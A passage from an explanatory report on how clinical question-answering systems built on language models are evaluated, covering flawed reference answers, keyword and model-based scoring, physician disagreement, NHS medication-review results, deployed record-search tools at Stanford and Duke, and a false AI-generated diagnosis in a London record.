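* **Text that is not a finding (11):** The software treated the discharge instruction "call if fever >101" as a fever, and the heading "Allergies" as a disease.
* **The wrong medication lists (10):** Questions about change compared drugs ordered during the stay with drugs prescribed at discharge.
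* **An invented order of events (8):** The reference answer put two conditions in an order that the chart did not support.

A system that makes the same mistake as the reference answers gets credit for it. This probably happened with the change questions, because EpiKG's comparison of admissions can also mix hospital orders with discharge prescriptions. The scoring program marked all 15 audited answers correct, but Stinard judged none of them fully correct.

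In most other categories, the faulty references made the system look worse than it was. On historical questions, for example, Stinard accepted 86.7% of the answers, while the program accepted only 46.7%. Correcting the references would therefore raise some scores and lower others, and could change which design looks best for a given type of question.

### Scoring by keyword

ClinicalBench's scoring program searches each answer for words listed for the question's category. For negation, these include "no", "denies", "absent" and "negative". For conditional questions, they include "if", "pending" and "depending". On uncertainty, family-history and conditional questions, any answer that contains a listed word passes, whether or not it matches the reference answer.

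For questions about current state, the program checks for words such as "current" and "active", but not whether the answer affirms or denies the condition. In Stinard's example, the answer "not found in current records" passes because it contains "current", even when the reference answer is that the condition is currently active.

The program can also count a refusal as a denial. One of Stinard's baseline systems looked up facts in the graph without a language model. For more than 98% of the questions, it found nothing and replied, "No relevant knowledge graph edges found."

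Suppose the question is whether the woman in the invented chart has pneumonia, and the reference answer is "Pneumonia is absent". The program first searches the reply for phrases that signal a refusal, such as "cannot determine" or "not mentioned", and finds none. It then finds the word "no" and marks the reply correct.

This fault gave the baseline 99.1% on negation questions and zero in every other category. Its overall score of 27.2% was higher than the 21.8% Claude Opus 4.6 scored without a record, although Stinard puts the baseline's real accuracy at zero.

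The table applies the four negation words above to three invented answers.

| Answer about pneumonia | Word found | Keyword result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No relevant knowledge graph edges found." | no | Correct | Refusal |
| "She has pneumonia but denies chest pain." | denies | Correct | Wrong |
| "The CT scan excluded pneumonia." | None | Wrong | Correct |

A model can also score well on negation by guessing. Without the patient record, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on these questions and Gemma 4 31B scored 74.5%. The routed graph raised Gemma's score by only 8.2 points, to 82.7%. Because Gemma scores so high without a record, its score on these questions is weak evidence of how well it reads negation in one.

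How refusals are scored also changes how much a system appears to help. An earlier version of the program gave credit for answers such as "insufficient information in the notes". Stinard fixed this and began requiring certain words in answers about sequence and change. Claude's score without a record fell from about 50% to 21.8%, while its score with the routed graph fell from about 76% to 68.5%. The gain from the graph therefore grew from about 26 points to 47, although Claude's answers were the same. The new rule penalizes a model for declining to answer when it has no record, even though declining is the best thing it could do.

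Longer answers also have an advantage because they contain more words that might match. Claude's answers averaged 337 characters and GPT-OSS 20B's averaged 139. However, a software fault cut off Claude's saved answers at 500 characters, which Stinard estimates lowered its scores by one to three points.

Stinard compared the program's verdicts with a physician's judgment (Stinard's own) on 240 answers. They agreed on 54.2%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

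kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies that the program and the physician would have agreed on about 44% of the answers by chance. The program was too strict on 97 answers and too lenient on 13. Most of these errors came from faulty references, but the two agreed on only 64.2% of the answers where the reference was correct.

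### Physicians who disagree

Human ratings avoid the keyword problem, but they also vary. Stinard and the two outside physicians rated answers to the same 50 questions. The table shows the percentage of answers judged correct and the gain from the routed graph in percentage points. For comparison, the first two rows show automatic scores on all 400 questions.

| Who judged the answers | No record | Routed graph | Gain |
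|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 21.8 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 28.5 | 57.0 | 28.5 |
| Stinard | 28 | 64 | 36 |
| Senior outside physician | 24 | 54 | 30 |
| Outside resident | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| At least two of the three physicians | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| Both outside physicians | 24 | 46 | 22 |
| Either outside physician | 64 | 74 | 10 |

The resident, a doctor still in specialist training, seems to have set a lower bar for a correct answer. The resident rated only 10 of the 100 answers as "partially correct", while the other two gave that rating to 22 and 29. So the resident counted as correct many answers that the senior physicians considered incomplete, especially those given without a record. Stinard had planned a practice round to align the ratings, but replaced it with written instructions. The kappa between the two outside physicians was 0.36.

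With so few questions, the resident's ratings could reliably detect only a gain of about 22 points or more, so the resident's result does not show that the graph was useless. But the size of the benefit depends on how strict the rater is. When partially correct answers count as correct, the gain by majority vote falls from 24 points to 12, and a 12-point gain could be due to chance.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show the effect of these choices. On the same 50 questions, the routed graph was right 46% of the time if both outside physicians had to approve an answer, and 74% if one was enough. Every row in the table shows some gain, so there is much stronger evidence that the graph beats having no record than there is for how much it helps. A ten-point difference between two papers may come entirely from how they scored the answers.

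### Automated judges

Many studies use a language model as the judge because physicians' time is expensive. Researchers usually check its judgments against people's on a sample, but a judge can agree well with people overall and still routinely miss a particular kind of error.

Zhang and colleagues found such a blind spot in CliniCIRCA. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported 602 errors of time and the human annotators found 608, but these were often different errors. The judge missed 169 of the 175 invented dates on home medicines and personal details. It also reported 200 errors that the annotators had not marked, which brought its total close to theirs. Most of those 200 concerned whether a date range was wrong or too broad, where the scoring categories overlap.

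The usual agreement statistics make it hard to see that the judge missed almost all errors of one kind. Only about 4% of the 15,891 statements contained an error, so a judge that approved everything would agree with the annotators 96% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. The real judge had a kappa of 0.655 and a Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories, of 0.972. Measured separately, agreement was 0.986 for correct statements and 0.669 for errors. The figure for errors is the most useful for judging a test of status errors, because those errors are rare, but it does not reveal the judge's failure on that one kind either.

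The same judge was far too strict in another task. When it checked 52 summaries written from the timelines, it flagged 262 errors, and the annotators upheld only 39. In one summary, they upheld five of the 100 errors it flagged. The judge still ranked the summaries fairly well from most to least faulty. Because the annotators worked from the judge's list of errors, we can learn little from this comparison about errors it missed.

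AlMannaa and colleagues found that programs for natural language inference, which estimate whether one text implies or contradicts another, sometimes marked down clinically correct answers because of negation or phrasing. For example, if the reference answer is "no evidence of pneumonia" and the model answers "pneumonia was ruled out", a program could miss that both exclude the disease. Most of full context's advantage on questions about time came from such a program's scores, which is another reason to treat that result cautiously.

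The team also had to choose a language model as a judge. They compared three and counted the cases in which the inference program found a contradiction but the judge gave a high score for correctness.

| Judge | Conflicts, EHR-DS-QA | Conflicts, EHRNoteQA |
|---|---|---|
| Selene 8B | 113 | 180 |
| Prometheus 8x7B | 98 | 220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71 | 42 |

They chose Qwen2.5 32B, citing its stability and its agreement with a program. But that program misreads some negations, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy. Selene and Prometheus, two models built for judging, also agreed with each other more often than either did with Qwen. Physicians' ratings of a sample of answers would have been a better basis for the choice.

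The judge in BRIE compares answers with the reference one fact at a time. Cahoon and colleagues tested it on 50 answers that two people had also checked. In deciding which reference facts an answer contained, the judge agreed with each person nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.61). The team did not report whether the judge's mistakes were concentrated in negated or outdated facts.

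### Questions with several right answers

Some disagreement arises because the question is ambiguous. "What treatment has she had for diabetes?" could mean her current drugs or every drug she has ever taken. If the reference answer lists only current drugs, a model that gives the full history will lose marks and may seem to have made an error of time.

Cahoon and colleagues measured the effect on 100 BRIE questions. They used a language model to write narrower versions of each question, which specified a period, topic or level of detail, and to answer each version. Four physicians then decided which of these answers also correctly answered the original question. They accepted at least one for 87 of the 100 questions.

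The team rescored the models' existing answers against whichever accepted answer matched best. Fact recall rose by an average of 0.12. Fact precision, the share of facts in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, rose by 0.14. The best and worst systems kept their ranks, but Kimi K2.6, given up to 180,000 tokens of recent notes, moved from tenth to fourth in recall.

These gains are an upper limit, because taking the best of several scores can raise a result but never lower it. Part of the increase would appear even if the alternatives were no better than the original reference. The new method can also score an answer too highly when a clinician needs one particular interpretation of the question. For example, a list of past treatments doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what the patient takes today. For questions about status, stating the period in the question is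 better than accepting answers about any period.

Physicians also disagreed about the reference answers. Two physicians reviewed the answer to each of BRIE's 675 original questions, and they disagreed on whether it was complete in 116 cases and on whether it was consistent with the chart in 41. The team examined 50 of the disputed answers and found that most disputes were about the preferred level of detail. They kept an answer in the final benchmark if at least one reviewer found nothing missing, irrelevant or invented, so some disputed answers remain.

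### What a sound test would need

At least two physicians should independently write or check each reference answer using the full chart, then settle their differences. Stinard plans a new version of ClinicalBench along these lines. The software that labels facts for the system under test should not also produce the reference answers. Before scoring, raters should practice on the same examples and agree on what counts as partially correct.

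A clinical test could score answers in pairs, as NevIR does, by asking the same question about two copies of the invented chart. The CT report could read "No evidence of pneumonia" in one copy and "Findings consistent with pneumonia" in the other, with the charts otherwise identical. A model that always answered "no" would get half of the charts right but would never get both charts in a pair right. In another pair, only one copy could include the note that the patient stopped metformin, which would test whether the model uses the newer evidence.

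Scoring should account for polarity, which is whether an answer affirms or denies a condition. The scorer should first work out which status the answer gives the condition in question, then compare that status with the reference. "Excluded", "ruled out" and "no evidence of" would then count as the same answer, and a "no" about something else would not affect the score. CliniCIRCA's scoring guide comes close to this for extracted statements, with separate codes for a lost negation, a lost expression of doubt, and a condition assigned to the wrong person. Researchers could test an automated judge by reversing the status in some correct answers and counting how many of the changes it catches.

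**Separate counts for each kind of error.** A false presence reports a condition that the patient does not have, and a false absence denies one that the patient does have. Overall accuracy combines them with refusals. Stinard proposes a safety score that counts each false presence twice:

safety score = 1 − (2 × false presences + other errors) / number of questions

The table applies it to three invented systems that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly.

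| System | False presences | False absences | Refusals | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 |

The score separates system A from the others but rates B and C as equally safe, although a refusal at least prompts the clinician to check the chart. Stinard chose the weight of two as a reasonable default and did not test other values. Publishing the three counts would let each hospital apply its own weights. The test should also count refusals separately for questions the record can answer and questions it cannot, because a refusal is an error only when the record can answer the question. For questions about time, it should also count how often a model reports a past condition as current, and how often it reports a current one as past.

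## What a wrong status can do to a patient

A wrong status harms a patient when someone acts on it, so the danger depends on the decision they make. The four cases below are invented.

| Model's answer | Truth | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| She has a clot in her leg | The clot resolved two years ago | A doctor restarts a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding |
| She takes metformin | She stopped because of her kidney function | A hospital doctor prescribes it again, and it builds up in her blood |
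| She is allergic to penicillin | A doctor suspected an allergy, but nobody tested for it | She gets a second-choice antibiotic for a serious infection |
| She does not have heart failure | She has it | A doctor prescribes verapamil, a heart drug that can make it worse |

In the first case, "no clot" would also be a poor answer. A past clot makes another more likely, so a doctor planning surgery or prescribing a contraceptive pill needs to know about it.

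### When a missed condition is worse than a false one

Stinard's safety score counts a false presence double because Stinard considers it more dangerous to act on a condition the patient doesn't have than to miss a real one. That is reasonable when the condition is a reason to treat, as with the clot, but usually wrong when it is a reason to avoid a drug or test. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy can die within minutes of a dose, whereas a patient wrongly labeled as allergic usually gets a less suitable antibiotic. It is also usually worse to miss a pregnancy before an X-ray, or heart failure before giving verapamil, than to record one that isn't there.

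In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) suggest the opposite weighting for reviews of patients' medicines. They note that counting missed risks more heavily than false alarms could better reflect the harm.

The choice of weight affects what a system should answer when it is unsure. Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Under Stinard's score, the expected penalties are:

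answer "present": 2 × (1 − p)

answer "absent": p

"Present" has the lower penalty only if p is above 2/3. A system tuned to this score would report a penicillin allergy as absent even if it assigned the allergy a 60% probability. If missing the allergy were ten times as bad as wrongly reporting it, the threshold would fall to 1/11, or about 9%.

The score also discourages refusals. Declining a question that the record can answer loses a full point, while guessing "absent" loses p, which is never more than one. A hospital would do better to set separate weights for allergies, current drugs and past illnesses, and to penalize a refusal less than a false denial.

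### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, on real records from England's National Health Service (NHS). The data covered 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. It contained coded entries but no doctors' notes, although some prescriptions included a typed instruction. The model read each patient's entries in date order, listed any problems with the medicines and proposed what to do.

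The team chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred met at least one standard indicator of risky prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Another hundred met none but were similar in age, sex, number of drugs and recent contact with their doctor. The last hundred also met none, and the model had flagged half of them as needing a change. After the team removed 23 patients with poor data, one clinician experienced in medication safety judged the model's output for the remaining 277.

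The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients needed a change. The model flagged all 206, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But its output was fully correct, including every problem and the proposed remedy, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). In 28 of the patients it rightly flagged, the model named only real problems but missed others.

The sample overrepresented complicated patients, and the model did worse on them, so it might do better in ordinary practice. But the clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably inflated the agreement between them. The model was also inconsistent. When the team repeated the test on patients the model had not flagged, the model left them unflagged only 62.9% of the time.

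The team identified 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 were factual, such as an error about what a drug contains. In the other 153, which were contextual, the model usually had the relevant medical knowledge but misjudged the patient's situation, the uncertainty, how the NHS works or the safe order of steps. The team did not count errors of time separately, but several of its examples depend on when something was true or on what the record leaves out.

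| Patient | Model's advice | What it overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 32, on the contraceptive pill, with a pregnancy recorded five months earlier | Stop the pill immediately | She might no longer be pregnant |
| Pregnant woman, 30, with two prescriptions for the antidepressant venlafaxine | Stop both, because they add up to 525 mg a day | One dose had replaced the other |
| Man, 95, with two similar blood pressure drugs listed as active | Treat them as a dangerous duplication | A note explained that one was a substitute while the other was out of stock |
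| Frail woman, 80, whose heart drugs had been stopped nine months earlier | Restart all of them | Stopping them was appropriate near the end of life |
| Woman, 39, with type 1 diabetes and no insulin on record | Start insulin urgently | She must already have been getting it from a hospital |

In the venlafaxine case, the model treated an old prescription as current, calculated an excessive dose, and advised stopping a drug that patients normally need to reduce gradually. In the insulin case, it assumed the patient was not receiving insulin because the family doctor's record did not show it. If another doctor had followed the advice without checking, the patient could have received insulin twice.

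The prompt had told the model to consider whether each issue was "current and active, or historical and resolved", so such an instruction is not a sufficient safeguard. The prompt also required decisive action, and the model could not ask for more information. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints may have made it overconfident.

An experienced clinician predicted the harm that would probably follow if somebody carried out the model's advice without review. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One case was rated potentially severe. The model had advised a woman with heart failure to stop verapamil immediately, without considering that she might need it to control her heart rate. No case was rated likely to cause death. The paper describes these as ratings of individual failures, but the percentages fit 147 cases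 (71, 64, 11 and 1), which is the number of patients without a fully correct output. The team cautions that reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances for catastrophic error than emergency care.

### Tools already in use

In September 2025, Stanford's hospitals gave about 7,000 clinicians access to ChatEHR, a chat tool that answers questions from a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 people had completed the training and that users had opened about 23,000 sessions in about three months. The team checked 719 summaries from that period and found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one such error.

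These figures do not show how many errors concerned status. In a manual review during the pilot, the main types of error were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and wrongly inferred care plans. The count of inaccuracies includes cases where a "probable" diagnosis became definite. As in BRIE, though, it may miss outdated facts, because Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each part of a summary against up to 200 similar passages from the record, which could include outdated ones.

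Stanford monitors the tool through usage logs, samples of summaries and users' ratings. About 5% of users give ratings, and a third of those ratings are negative. Ratings can't reveal errors that users don't notice. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, 60% of the platform's use now comes through programming interfaces that run automated tasks, such as screening groups of patients for a transfer or a service. For those fixed tasks, Stanford keeps test sets with clinicians' answers and repeats the tests when a model changes.

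Duke University's hospitals use a similar tool, Scout, which links every claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. In an earlier randomized trial, Scout shortened tasks by 37.6% without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. A manual check of 187 claims in that trial found no fabrications, though with so few claims the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The check is also weak evidence about wrong status, because an outdated statement is not a fabrication. The 2026 study did not retest Scout's accuracy or measure what happened to patients.

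Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the option to search a patient's whole record with a two-year window. The median cost of searching the whole record was $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searching the last 30 days. A search may now miss a clot from three years ago unless a note from the last two years mentions it.

Other hospitals can run such tools on their own computers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several open models answered questions from Finnish records accurately but still made clinically significant errors. It recommends using the models to support clinicians, not to make decisions alone.

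Patients also use chatbots to read their records. Shah and colleagues mention ChatGPT for Health and Claude for Health, but give no error rates for either. A patient may know better than any doctor whether she still takes a drug, but she is less likely to notice that a chatbot has changed "cannot exclude" to "no".

### A false diagnosis in a London record

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the closest reported incident, in which a London patient was invited to diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. A summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool used at a family doctor's practice, had added diabetes and suspected heart disease to his record.

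The patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. According to Patient Safety Learning, which quotes Nolan's article, the summary instead described chest pain, breathlessness and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". An NHS doctor called the episode a one-off human error and said the practice used AI in a limited, supervised way.

This error was a fabrication or a mix-up rather than a misreading of "denies" or "history of", but it shows that a false diagnosis can pass from a model's summary into the record and trigger an action in the health system. None of these studies and news reports describes a patient injured because a model misread a condition's status. This is limited reassurance, because neither the ChatEHR nor the Scout deployment study measured harm to patients.

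### How an error passes unnoticed and returns to the record

Wrong answers about status are usually fluent and medically plausible. Someone who knows the invented patient would not be surprised to read "She takes metformin for type 2 diabetes." The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes the same problem in tools that write notes from conversations, where a busy clinician glances at a plausible note and approves it.

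Checking the source may not reveal the error if the answer quotes a real sentence without its date, heading or negation. Omissions are even harder to spot because there is no wrong sentence to check. In Cahoon and colleagues' tests, even the best system left out at least a fifth of the facts. Shah and colleagues also warn that users may verify less as they get used to AI-generated text.

A wrong answer can mislead both people and software once a clinician pastes it into a note. Suppose that on 3 October a doctor asks an assistant about the invented patient's drugs, gets the wrong answer "on metformin", and copies it into a referral letter. The letter carries the doctor's signature and a later date than the clinic note that recorded the end of the treatment. A search that favors recent documents will rank the letter higher, and a later answer can cite it as a source.

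An error can reach the patient in fewer steps when a tool writes directly into the record. The Next Web quotes a watchdog's warning that errors may persist unless the patient notices them, and reports that no body oversees AI note-writing tools across England. Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that members of an NHS advisory group warned that clinically relevant information could be lost. A discharge summary that omits a stopped drug could mislead the next doctor even if every sentence in it is true.

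Hospitals could reduce the risk by permanently labeling AI-generated text and having search tools trace it back to the original entry. A label alone may not be enough, because the London patient's false diagnosis was in an entry marked as AI-generated.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Links to source sentences have the most support. In Scout, clicking a citation opens the note or data point behind the claim, which makes an invented fact easier to catch. But the trial tested Scout as a whole, so it didn't measure how much the links contributed. Links also protect only users who open them, and Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring how often users do. ChatEHR did not yet have automatic citations when they wrote their report, and they described the handling of time as an unresolved problem.

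For the invented patient, a link to the discharge summary would lead to a real sentence that supports the wrong answer. A date beside the claim would help more, because a doctor reading "on metformin (discharge summary, 12 September)" on 3 October would have a reason to ask whether anything has changed. The display should distinguish the date of the note from the date of the event, and show where copied text first appeared. The evidence that dates help is indirect. Kwon and colleagues' software was less accurate at finding errors in records without its tools for searching by time and condition, but the experiment did not test whether clinicians notice dates on a screen.

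Showing conflicting entries together would address the metformin error most directly, because the doctor would see both the discharge summary and the later note that the drug had been stopped. EpiKG sorts the facts it retrieves into four views, one of them for conflicts, but Stinard did not test that view separately. This approach can work only if the search finds both entries. In a long record full of copied text, it could also flag so many trivial conflicts that clinicians ignore them.

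A model should refuse to answer when the record lacks the answer, but the wording of the refusal matters. Under ChatEHR's instructions, the model must explain that the information is missing from the data or may lie outside the selected period. Stanford chose these instructions from three versions after a physician scored answers to 50 questions about ten patients. The questions covered diagnosis, interpretation and treatment, so the scores are weak evidence that the model refuses when it should. The NHS patient with type 1 diabetes would make a good test. A safe answer would state that the family doctor's record lists no insulin, that a hospital may be supplying it, and that somebody should check before prescribing more.
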